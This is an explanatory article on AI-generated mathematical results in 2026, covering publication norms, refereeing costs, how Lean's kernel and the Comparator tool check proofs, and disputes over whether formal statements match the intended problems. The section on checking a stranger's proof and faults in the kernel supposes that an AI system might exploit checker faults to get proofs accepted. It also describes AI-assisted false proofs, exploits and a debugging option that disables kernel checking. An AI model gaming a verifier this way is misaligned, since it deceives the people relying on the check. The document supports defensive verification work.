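| August 2026, OpenAI | Ten advances on long-standing problems | Lean, for all ten | Complaints about uncited work | Five days |
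| October 2026, OpenAI | Progress on 372 problems | Lean, for 42% | Three manuscripts withdrawn and 14 revised | One to three days |
| November 2026, Anthropic | New results on lattice cryptography | Lean | A panel found that the US standards still hold | At once |

### What mathematicians have asked for

Before the August announcement, mathematicians had already set out what they wanted from AI companies. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) objected to companies announcing results in press releases or blog posts, often without a paper that anyone could evaluate. It said such posts can support peer review but can't replace it. It asked companies that work with mathematicians to meet at least the standards mathematicians expect of one another, including disclosing the tools used, looking for earlier work and crediting it,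 and keeping human authors responsible for every argument and citation. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

In its August announcement, OpenAI expressed respect for the signatories of the Leiden Declaration but followed only part of their advice. It published papers and accepted responsibility for their correctness, but it disagreed about authorship. The declaration reserves both credit and responsibility for people, while OpenAI argued that putting a human author's name on a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the proof was produced. OpenAI's argument is stronger here, because a reader deciding how closely to check a proof needs to know whether any person worked through it, and a human byline would suggest that somebody had.

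The mathematician profbachman argues in the Substack post *The Leiden Declaration* that the declaration's recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than to preserve its values. He would rather mathematicians develop new standards for publication, credit and the evaluation of machine-generated results.

A smaller group wrote more detailed advice in September. OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about joining an external advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts. According to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, its nine members take no payment and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that the members have signed nothing that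 limits what they can say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements. Their task was to advise OpenAI on how to release its results, not to referee them, so the group's involvement is no evidence that the proofs are right.

AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), it first asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. If companies continue, it said, a mathematician who fully understands a result should publish it and give talks about it in the usual way. If nobody understands the result yet, the company has to do more of the work, starting with a thorough literature search for related ideas. It should cite the papers that introduced those ideas even if its model found them independently. Under that rule, the August complaint would not depend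 on what anyone at OpenAI knew.

OpenAI said that it had drawn on this advice for the October release. How closely it followed the advice varies from one item to the next:

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Continued, saying that such tests help it develop tools for scientists |
| Cite related work and write readable papers | Promised better citations and exposition in future releases |
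| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, and said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives |
| Record later changes | Kept every earlier version public |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Did so for ten results |
| Publish the time and cost for each result | Gave an average for computing use |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible, and state clearly where this is missing | Supplied complete Lean proofs for 42%, with a warning about the rest |
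| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Said that the model had tried about 4,000 problems |
| Fund work to understand the results, with independent nonprofits choosing the projects | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

Some of the gaps are hard to excuse because filling them would have taken little work. If nearly every paper came from a single prompt, OpenAI could easily have published all the prompts, which readers would want because a prompt can contain a hint. Better citations take more work, but AGMAI pointed out that companies can use language models to improve them substantially before releasing anything. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* left better citations for later, two months after the complaint about uncited work.

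### Who pays for the reading

The sign error is an argument for early release. OpenAI's repository dates one of the three withdrawn manuscripts 18 September, so the company apparently had 18 days to find the mistake before publication. The mistake was found within a day of publication. Keeping results secret also harms mathematicians, who may spend months on a problem that a company has already solved. AGMAI therefore wants companies to release significant results as soon as possible, and it accepts papers without formal proofs when formalising them would cause unacceptable delays.

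OpenAI gets the publicity on the first day, before other people do most of the reading. On 7 October an association of professional mathematicians complained that nobody in the field had asked for this work. 金融界 reported that the association saw publishing more than 700 documents at once as a display of power rather than scholarship. The association urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, and Terence Tao shared the statement.

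Even finding out what was in the release took work. Fortnow catalogued the parts closest to theoretical computer science, combinatorics and logic, which came to 103 groups of results and 188 papers. Readers could use the catalogue to find relevant manuscripts and see which had Lean proofs, but someone still had to read the papers without them.

Refereeing the whole release would take about 1,100 working days, which comes to $550,000 if a referee's day costs $500. That is more than it cost to produce the 372 results, not counting failed attempts. Leech and colleagues estimated $100 to $1,000 per result, or between $37,000 and $372,000 in total. OpenAI could afford to pay for the refereeing, but it would have more difficulty finding enough specialists who were free, and they would have to take the time from their own research or from refereeing other people's work.

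Volunteer readers also choose what to read, and they tend to prefer famous problems. They may find an error in a major theorem quickly but miss one in a minor paper for years. Early release is therefore a better check on the best-known results than on the collection as a whole.

If mathematicians refused to work with OpenAI, as the association urged, they would avoid this labour, but the manuscripts would stay online and fewer competent people would look at them. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard later that month and preferred to keep working with companies. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), they called for lasting partnerships guided by the mathematics community. They also wanted subject experts to guide how formal libraries are built, and universities to change their incentives as the value of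 different kinds of scholarly work changes. New incentives could earn credit for people who check AI-generated proofs.

The most effective way for companies to reduce the reading is to formalise more of their proofs before release. One of the October manuscripts is a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how the prime numbers are spread out. It proved part of the Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped to prove in full in November. At the First Proof referees' pace, one person would need about 25 working days to read it. But the paper came with a Lean proof, which somebody outside OpenAI had rechecked by 10 October. According to Leech and colleagues, the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library, which leaves little room for mistranslation. A specialist who trusts Lean could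 compare those nine lines with the intended theorem in an afternoon.

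## How does a proof assistant check a proof?

A specialist can skip the 199-page proof of a theorem about the zeta function and just compare nine lines of Lean with the theorem, but only if Lean was right to accept the proof. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and it has more than 250,000 installations, according to slides from Lean (2026).

### Statements, terms and the kernel

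In most programming languages, every value has a type, such as whole number for 17 or text for "hello". Lean extends this idea to mathematics by treating a statement as a type and a proof of it as a value, or term, of that type. To check a proof, Lean's kernel works out the term's type and compares it with the statement.

This small theorem says that if two statements both hold, they also hold in the opposite order:

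```
theorem swap_parts (p q : Prop)
    (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first two lines state the theorem. Here `p` and `q` stand for any two statements, `∧` means "and", and `h` is a proof that both are true. The theorem claims `q ∧ p`. The third line is the proof. `h.right` is the half of `h` that proves `q`, `h.left` is the half that proves `p`, and `And.intro` joins them into a proof of both. The kernel computes that the whole term has type `q ∧ p`, checks that this matches the statement, and accepts the theorem. If the two halves were swapped, the term would have type `p ∧ q` and Lean would reject it, although a human reader would probably let it pass.

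Sometimes the kernel must calculate before it can compare two types. To accept 2 + 2 = 4, it evaluates both sides and gets the same number.

Most people write long proofs using tactics, which are programs that search for a proof term, instead of writing the term themselves. On Lean's home page, the entire proof of Euler's four-square identity is the name of one tactic, `grind`. A faulty tactic does little harm as long as the kernel checks the term it produces. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0, from August 2026, mention a bug in `grind` that in one case led to a proof the kernel rejected.

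Authors can also build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. They cite a Mathlib theorem by name, as a paper cites a textbook, but the kernel has already checked the theorem. The official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to recheck the whole library, according to Lean Kernel Arena, a site that tests Lean checkers.

### Gaps and added assumptions

A Lean file can compile even when some of its proofs are missing. Authors write `sorry` in place of a missing proof so that they can work on the rest first. Lean's editor puts blue double ticks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, but Lean's reference manual warns that the ticks also appear when the theorem relies on an earlier one that contains `sorry`.

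Lean treats each of these gaps as an axiom, a statement that it accepts without proof. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom that the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. The example above depends on none. Much ordinary mathematics uses one or more of Lean's three standard axioms, which are the first three in this table:

| Axiom in the list | What it means |
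|---|---|
| `propext` | Two statements that imply each other count as equal |
| `Quot.sound` | Objects that a definition groups together count as equal, as 1/2 and 2/4 do |
| `Classical.choice` | One may pick an element from any collection that isn't empty |
| `sorryAx` | The theorem, or something it relies on, is incomplete |
| A name containing `_native` | Lean ran compiled code for a calculation, and the kernel accepted the result without redoing it |
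| Anything else | Somebody added an assumption |

Some added assumptions are legitimate. For example, a mathematician may openly assume a published theorem that Mathlib lacks. The new result is then only as reliable as that theorem.

### Checking a stranger's proof

Checking the axiom list is enough if the author is honest. A stranger's file needs more care, because Lean can run arbitrary code while compiling a proof, which can interfere with the check. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead. This seems to me a sensible precaution for any community, because an AI system trained to get proofs accepted might exploit a fault in the checker even if nobody wanted it to.

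 For such files, Lean's developers maintain a tool called Comparator. As the manual and Reservoir's *Comparator* describe it, the full procedure has four steps:

1. Write the theorem in a separate challenge file, with `sorry` in place of the proof, before compiling anything the stranger sent. The stranger then can't pass off an easier theorem as the real one. The order matters because compiling the submission first could alter the challenge file.
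2. Rebuild the submission from its source text in a sandbox, which stops a program from changing the rest of the computer. This rules out doctored compiled files and code that tampers with the verdict.
3. Compare the two files. Comparator requires the statement and every definition behind it to be identical in both, and it rejects any axiom that isn't on a permitted list. This rules out redefined terms, altered notation, `sorry` and hidden assumptions.
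4. Run the whole proof through the kernel again, then through a second kernel that other people wrote. The rerun catches theorems that a program inserted without a kernel check. The second kernel catches faults in the first, unless it has a fault that lets the same proof through.

Some of these tricks take very little skill. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that one of Lean's debugging options turns kernel checking off. For their test of AI systems, they ran Comparator in a separate container with no network access and gave it only the source text of each proof, so an AI system would have gained nothing by editing its own copy of Mathlib.

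Other tools do parts of the same job. lean4checker reruns compiled proofs through the kernel, and SafeVerify and Pantograph compare a submission with a trusted challenge, according to a list on Reservoir, Lean's package directory.

Comparator can accept a useless answer if the challenge is badly designed. Suppose the solver must fill in "true" or "false" for the Riemann hypothesis and prove that the answer is right. The solver can instead fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Comparator accepts this, so its documentation requires a further check, possibly by a person, whenever a solver supplies a definition. People also have to judge whether the formal statement matches the original problem, since Comparator takes the challenge file as given.

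### Faults in the kernel

In the summer of 2026, people found several ways to make Lean's kernel accept a false theorem, some with AI help. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd. The file contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it.

Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False`, a statement from which every other statement follows. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report, according to extracts from their post-mortem that skybrian posted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They released a patched version the same day. The kernel had failed to check certain inputs to a data type's definition when those inputs did not affect the type's contents. Lean's ordinary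 front end does check them, so an author could have exploited the fault only by sending the definition directly to the kernel.

Comparator alone would not have stopped this proof, according to Lean's release notes of 28 July. The proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel, because of an unrelated fault that nanoda's developer had just fixed. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda fault. The false proof had to exploit two separate faults to pass both kernels, but that protection depended on keeping both up to date.

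More faults followed. The August notes for Lean 4.33.0 list five that could let a false theorem through, including Kumar's and one that, according to Lean's notes of 22 July, Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Two of the five could get past Comparator when it used only Lean's own kernel. Lean 4.33.1 fixed other faults on 21 August. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported one of these using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then built two exploits for it. nanoda caught both exploits but accepted a bogus proof that relied on another fault fixed in the same release.

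A second kernel's origins matter too. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean derives from the official kernel and probably shares some of its faults. Lean4lean did share the fault behind the Collatz proof. But Lean's developers believe it did not have the August fault, which nanoda shared with the official kernel, so running a related kernel as a third check can still help.

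Faults elsewhere in Lean can also fool a reader. In September, the security company Trail of Bits showed a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem with blue ticks beside it. The "proof" exploited a fault in a function that cuts up text, according to the company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the company found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

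Other proof assistants have had similar faults, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes. Lean's developers responded by adding checks to the kernel and recommending several kernels for suspicious proofs. Lean Kernel Arena now tests 36 checkers, including one written in COBOL, on 97 invalid proofs. In late November, the official kernel and another checker, nano-lean, both rejected all 97. Nano-lean can recheck Mathlib in about a minute, so a second check takes very little time. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) uses Lean to prove parts of a kernel correct and has already exposed one fault.

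The Collatz file attracted attention because its conclusion was sensational. A false lemma in an obscure paper might have gone unnoticed for much longer. But once developers fix a kernel, anyone can rerun old proofs through it in minutes or hours. There is no equally quick way to recheck the other papers approved by a referee who missed an error.

### From prose to Lean

AI systems often find a proof in prose first. Having an AI system translate that prose into Lean is called autoformalisation. For Erdős Problem 728, Barreto used Aristotle, a Lean-proving system from the company Harmonic, to certify GPT-5.2 Pro's argument. Boris Alexeev then ran Aristotle on its own proof to simplify it. The result was still hard for people to read, so *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) used ChatGPT to turn the Lean back into prose.

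In 2008, the mathematician Thomas Hales estimated that a person took about a week to formalise one page of a textbook. AI systems can now formalise whole research papers. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised all seven target theorems from two papers on Erdős problems, proving 258 lemmas and theorems without a `sorry`. Another system, Aristotle, failed on both papers after tens of hours, so success still depends heavily on which system is used. Some projects also need expert help. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) mentions a result in mathematical physics for which one mathematician guided an AI system for ten days.

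The length of a proof is a poor guide to how much work it takes to formalise. LeanMarathon needed 3,988 lines of Lean for Problem 1196, the one about primitive sets. The unit distance disproof took 18 pages in prose, but its formalisation ran to 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Most of those lines prove a deep theorem that the prose proof could cite. Mathlib didn't contain the theorem, so the formalisation had to derive it from first principles.

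Lean usually rejects a mistake in translating the proof, but it may not catch one in translating the statement. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Solvers to Research* that a translation can compile, and even have a valid proof, when its meaning differs from the original.

### Tests in which only a checked proof counts

Two tests in 2026 gave AI systems open problems and counted only proofs that a kernel had accepted. In May, Google DeepMind reported that its agent had resolved nine of 353 Erdős statements (about 2.5%) and 44 of 492 conjectures (about 9%) from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). The Erdős statements came from a public library of open problems written in Lean, which *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes.

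In *OEIS Open* (2026), the agent works with a pool of proof sketches, which are Lean files that compile but still have gaps marked `sorry`. Copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro revise the sketches using Lean's error messages. The copies can also pass individual gaps to AlphaProof, which searches through possible proof steps. The agent stops when a sketch has no gaps left and passes validation.

Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine resolved statements covered seven Erdős problems, of which the agent had unambiguously resolved four. Whether it had resolved a fifth depended on how one interpreted "density". The agent had settled only some parts or a variant of the other two, and both remain open.

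Bloom had criticised earlier attempts to measure AI with his site, partly because its problems vary so much in difficulty. For FrontierMath Erdős, he chose 68 conjectures he considered difficult and important enough for a high-level journal. Fifty of the Lean statements came from the same library as DeepMind's statements. An AI system translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one. Epoch AI, which ran the test, acknowledged that errors could remain and was looking for more expert reviewers.

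Each of five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. In the results published on 1 September, GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. Two earlier OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable resolved none. Astra also disproved Problem 1, but at a cost of $405. The attempt went over budget because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, and the costs in the test were calculated at about half the real rate. Adamczewski and Bloom left that result out of the score.

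They also gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. Counting every attempt, it resolved five conjectures:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which every selection of numbers has a different sum. Erdős conjectured a limit on how tightly such sets can be packed, and Astra found a way to pack them more tightly than that.

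The official run cost roughly $20,000 for two resolutions, or $10,000 each. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 for five, or about $44,000 each. These figures include the failures, which companies often leave out when they announce results. The figures may understate how much mathematics the models could do, because a model got no credit for a correct argument it couldn't formalise within the budget. A proof that needed 1.2 million lines of Lean would have had little chance on a budget of $300.

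No expert had to read a failed proof in any of the 340 official attempts. In First Proof's second batch, referees had to work through 19 solutions that the editors then rejected. Bloom chose the problems and reviewed the statements before the test, and afterwards he tried to understand the five solutions. The Lean proof for Problem 74 shows only that a function with a certain property exists, but Bloom could also suggest which function it was after reading the argument.

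## What can be wrong with a proof that the computer accepts?

Lean's kernel can't check whether a formal statement matches the question a mathematician originally asked. If the two differ, every step of the proof can be correct and the original question may still be open. For this reason, Bloom had to review the machine-translated statements in Epoch AI's test himself.

### Two Erdős problems with more than one version

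Sometimes the error comes before the Lean formalization, because the problem's original wording doesn't match what its author meant. Problem 728 is about factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Erdős asked for numbers a, b and n for which a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. Both a and b had to be at least a fixed fraction of n, and a + b had to exceed n by more than a certain multiple of log n.

This is trivial if taken literally. If a equals n, then (a + b − n)! is b!, so the two products are identical and one divides the other. Any large b will do. Erdős presumably meant something harder, so people on the forum settled on a version in which a and b must also fall short of n by a fixed fraction, which rules out setting a equal to n. Barreto's AI tools proved that version. A Lean proof of the original wording would have been very short, and the kernel would have accepted it too.

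Problem 124 is about the numbers that can be made by adding powers of chosen bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, using each power of each base at most once. Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large number can be made this way if the values of 1/(d − 1) for each base d add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the total is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

The difficulty depends on whether 1, which is every base to the power zero, counts as a power. If it does, the proof takes a few lines. Suppose all the powers are listed in increasing order, and x is any one of them. The smaller powers of each base d add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), so the smaller powers of all the bases together add up to at least x − 1. Each power is therefore at most one more than the sum of those before it, so by a known criterion every positive whole number is a sum of powers from the list, each used at most once. Without the 1s, each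 base's total drops by one and the argument fails.

The AI system proved the version that allows 1. The headlines cited a 1996 paper by Erdős and three co-authors, whose conjecture is much harder because it must still hold after 1 and any number of other small powers are removed. Bloom was right that the proof settled a question Erdős had asked, but it was not the question in the headlines.

A Lean statement could match the English wording of either problem exactly and still fail to express the intended question. A reader has to know the literature or try a few simple cases to notice this.

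### Six kinds of mismatch

Translation into Lean can introduce mismatches of its own. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) divides verification into three layers. The first is derivational validity, or whether each step follows, which the kernel checks. The second is representational fidelity, the paper's term for statement fidelity, which an expert has to check. The third is epistemic significance, or whether the result is new and worth knowing, which a research community decides over time.

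They then list six kinds of mismatch that an expert should look for. Two of their examples come from Flyspeck, the project that formally proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack balls.

| Mismatch | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifier scope | "For every" and "there is" come in the wrong order | Flyspeck's bound contains an error term with a constant that may differ from one packing to another, but the intended theorem needs one constant for all packings |
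| Reformulation | The authors replace the question with a more convenient one | Flyspeck bounded density inside finite containers, so somebody had to check that this gives the usual result for infinite packings |
| Local definitions | The authors write their own definition of a standard idea | OpenAI's ten August proofs rely on 218 of these |
| Restricted domain | The formal statement covers fewer cases than the question | The Connes statement tests one of its conditions only on spaces in the same Lean "universe", or size class, as the group |
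| Condition met by construction | The proof shows that an object meets a condition, but it may not be the intended object | The dispute over the Connes result |
| Encoding | A claim about computing depends on how the authors model a computer | One August statement defines its own Turing machines and its own version of the complexity class NP |

The list contains things to check, and an entry doesn't mean that anyone has found an error. Flyspeck's leader, Thomas Hales, disclosed the reformulation. The universe restriction should also be harmless, because testing spaces of modest size is enough for a countable group, but only a specialist would know that. The quantifier problem is more worrying, because Hales's team had worked very carefully for years and a reader pointed it out only in 2017, three years after they finished.

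Kallel and El Louadi have not tried the list on a large collection of proofs, and it already looks incomplete. Problems 728 and 124 don't fit it well, because the informal question had several versions. The list also has no entry for a Lean file that omits the paper's main theorem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works with Lean, found about 38 of these among the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, or 13%, according to a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon. One example is a paper with a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard adds that OpenAI never claimed that the Lean code covered the main theorem in these cases.

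In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) suggest comparing the theorem proved in Lean, the theorem stated in the manuscript, and the achievement claimed in the announcement. For Lech's conjecture, the Lean theorem was weaker than the one in the manuscript. For Problem 124, the proof was correct, but the announcement overstated what it achieved.

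### How much an expert has to read

OpenAI's August release made the comparison with Lean easier by putting the formal statements in separate files from the proofs. Kallel and El Louadi measured 20.6 MB of proofs and 55.6 KB of statements, so someone checking fidelity has to read about 0.26% of the Lean code. Anyone can recompute these figures from OpenAI's public repository.

The 38 theorem statements depend on 218 local definitions. A reader has to compare each of these with the standard meaning, because local definitions haven't had the many readers and users that Mathlib's definitions have. The statement about spherical codes introduces 60 local definitions and the Connes statement 22, while the statements about Ramsey numbers and non-sofic groups introduce only three each.

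Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist. That would help, though their count doesn't separate definitions that duplicate something in Mathlib from definitions of ideas that Mathlib lacks. It also counts a one-line abbreviation the same as a model of computation.

Kallel and El Louadi argue that automated proof checking removes a check on the theorem's statement. A referee who read a proof line by line had to understand the objects in it, and so would often notice if the theorem was badly stated. When a kernel checks the steps instead, someone has to read the statement separately, which is dull work that earns no credit and teaches the reader no new technique. The release's "agent-reviewed" status suggests that no human expert had done this, although Kallel and El Louadi concede that someone may have read the statements without recording it.

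### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

The Connes statement is 223 lines long, and the right specialist could read it in an afternoon. Kallel and El Louadi report that in the four weeks after its release, no such specialist publicly explained what it meant, while people argued about almost everything else.

The conjecture is about groups, which are collections of operations that can be combined and undone. Every group can be used to build another object, its group von Neumann algebra, and different groups sometimes produce the same algebra. Around 1980 Alain Connes conjectured that this can't happen if the group is ICC and has Kazhdan's property (T), a form of rigidity. MathWorld's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* defines an ICC group as an infinite group in which every conjugacy class is infinite, except that of the identity. An element that commutes with every element of the group is alone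 in its class, so a group with even one such element besides the identity is not ICC.

Disproving the conjecture required two different groups that met both conditions and had the same algebra. OpenAI's model produced an infinite family of such pairs.

J. L. Nielsen's rebuttal appeared the next day. The Chinese technology journalist 梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！*, reported that Nielsen had traced all 37,000 lines of the Lean code and concluded that one of the groups met neither condition. Nielsen argued that the lemmas about ICC dealt with a transformed version of the group and missed some elements of the original. Nielsen conceded that the code might have proved all its stated theorems, but said the problem was how those theorems related to the conjecture.

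Kallel and El Louadi report that a mathematician at OpenAI then rebutted the rebuttal and that commentators found an apparent error in its group theory. Others noticed that Nielsen's institution seemed to exist only as a website and that the text looked machine-generated. Some people asked language models which side was right. In mid-September, theHigherGeometer (2026) was still sharing the rebuttal's abstract, which ends "The conjecture remains open."

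The certificate didn't end the dispute, partly because Nielsen's rebuttal came with its own Lean proofs, which Nielsen said compiled without errors or gaps. If Lean is sound, the same formal statement can't be both proved and disproved in it, so the two sets of files must have been about different statements. Readers couldn't use Lean to determine which one matched Connes's question.

Still, the certificate should have narrowed the argument more than it did. OpenAI's formal statement explicitly requires ICC, and Kallel and El Louadi found that it defines ICC in the standard way. If the definitions are right, the kernel has already checked that the lemmas apply to the groups in the theorem. If those groups differed from the ones in the manuscript, the manuscript would need correcting, but the conjecture would still be false. So Kallel and El Louadi go too far when they argue that nobody could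 settle this kind of objection from the statement alone. A specialist who accepted the 22 local definitions could have set aside Nielsen's point about the lemmas without reading the other 37,000 lines.

The best evidence came from a different proof. Zhou (2026), *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, gives another counterexample, found mainly by GPT-5.6 Sol and other AI tools under Zhou's guidance. Zhou had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, five days before OpenAI's announcement. The paper is mostly an ordinary prose proof, with selected parts checked in Lean, and Zhou thanks several mathematicians for comments, including one who read the manuscript carefully. Zhou explains that both constructions combine a commutative group with a second group that acts on it. OpenAI's model changed the commutative part, so that one group had elements of order four and the other had none,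 while Zhou kept both parts and changed the action.

So Connes's conjecture is false, and MathWorld lists it as disproved. OpenAI's stronger result, the infinite family, has had less outside checking. Sienicki and Sienicki reviewed the record in September and found only one assessment of that result, according to which the main construction is sound. They also point out that Zhou's pair of groups doesn't confirm the whole family.

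According to Zhou, specialists already thought the original conjecture was too broad and had formulated a narrower one about groups called higher-rank lattices. Neither counterexample settles the narrower conjecture. As with Problem 124, the literal question had come to differ from the one that experts care about most.

Critics can also misread a statement. In the same set of reviews, one reviewer found an apparent error in OpenAI's result on quantum games and could have supported it with a counterexample. The original formula had a bar over one symbol, which turned "success" into "failure". Software had lost the bar when it extracted the text from the PDF, so the reviewer had refuted a formula that wasn't in the paper. The review project withdrew the objection. After that, Sienicki and Sienicki knew of no confirmed error in any of the ten main results.

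### Proof as a social process

People have argued about the limits of mechanical checking since the 1970s, when some computer scientists hoped to prove that programs were correct. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected in 1979 that mathematicians trust a theorem because many people have read, doubted, simplified, taught and used it, not because someone has derived it formally. They argued that proofs about programs would be so long and tedious that nobody would treat them this way.

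James Fetzer made a different objection in 1988. He argued that a formal proof relates formal objects to one another, but a running computer is a physical object, so no proof can guarantee what it will do. Kallel and El Louadi apply the same reasoning to mathematics. A program can only compare formal things, so it can't check a formal statement against an informal question until someone gives it a formal version of the question. Whether that version matches the question is the same problem again, so at some point a person has to decide without a proof.

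Fetzer's objection is the stronger of the two, because it would hold even if everyone enjoyed reading formal proofs. It shows that nobody can *prove* fidelity, but not that machines can't check it even in principle, which is what Kallel and El Louadi conclude. An expert who compares a statement with a question is making a fallible judgement, and an AI system might do the same, though how well it does so has to be measured.

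After OpenAI's October release, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) returned to their argument in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They make three objections: someone has to check the definitions, someone has to check the checker, and a proof that nobody can read is of little use even if the definitions and the checker are perfect.

### Definitions that many people have read

DeMillo and Lipton illustrate the first objection with Euler's formula for solids with flat faces. The formula states that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 4. Euler hadn't excluded such shapes, and mathematicians needed about a century to find a definition that did.

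The example shows that definitions are hard, but a proof assistant would probably have helped. Anyone proving the formula in Lean has to define "solid" first, and if the definition includes picture frames, the proof will fail. A definition that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and nothing looks wrong.

One reply is that people have much less to read than the size of these proofs suggests. This is convincing for the result on non-sofic groups, which has three local definitions, but less convincing for the result on spherical codes, which has 60.

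A better answer is to use a statement from a shared library. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had written with Claude. It consisted of more than 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof the next day. They could do this quickly because Alpöge had proved Mathlib's own version of the hypothesis, which experts had written and examined before his proof existed. Two independent tools confirmed that his statement matched Mathlib's.

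Even Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis had needed repair. The hypothesis concerns where the zeta function equals zero. The function has no value at 1, but Lean requires functions to have a value everywhere, so it assigns one that nobody chose. If that value had been zero, Mathlib's early statement would have been false even if the actual hypothesis is true. Buzzard and a colleague noticed the risk. Two other mathematicians then showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes 1.

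Mathematicians can also test a definition by connecting it to something simpler. Andrew Sutherland, who edits a number theory journal, used known equivalences to link Alpöge's result to inequalities that don't mention the zeros of the zeta function. A reader who doubts Lean's definition can look at those inequalities instead. This makes an unnoticed mistake much less likely, though it doesn't prove that the definition is faithful, since Fetzer's argument rules out such a proof.

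Most results won't get this treatment. Fukui limits his argument to famous problems that people can state using an existing library. He thinks a statement deserves more scrutiny when the proof's author chose it.

### Trusting a kernel and trusting a referee

For their second objection, DeMillo and Lipton list what a reader of a Lean proof has to trust: the AI model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the kernel, the compiler and the operating system. The model's reasoning doesn't belong on the list, because the kernel checks only the finished proof. The other items are fair, and the faults people found in Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026 show that the risk is real. DeMillo and Lipton also warn that a single false lemma in a shared library would let people prove anything.

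But mathematicians already trust a great deal that they haven't checked. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, the Stanford doctoral student Nesterov (2026) knows of nobody who has ever submitted a paper that strictly follows the formal definition of a proof. Fukui cites a mathematician who thought that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. Fukui also describes how Vladimir Voevodsky found mistakes in his own work years after publishing it. The mistakes had survived because people rarely check a trusted author's hard technical arguments.

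Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, agrees that trusting Lean is like trusting an expert, but he dislikes the implication. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he writes that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't think he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. By that standard, mathematicians don't know most of the theorems they cite, whoever checked them. But anyone can rerun the kernel's check, unlike a referee's review.

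Review by other mathematicians can also fail to settle whether a proof is correct. Shinichi Mochizuki announced a proof of the *abc* conjecture in 2012, two prominent mathematicians reported a gap in it in 2018, and a journal published it in 2021. The dispute has lasted much longer than the one over Connes, and mathematicians as a whole still haven't accepted the proof.

### Proofs that nobody has read

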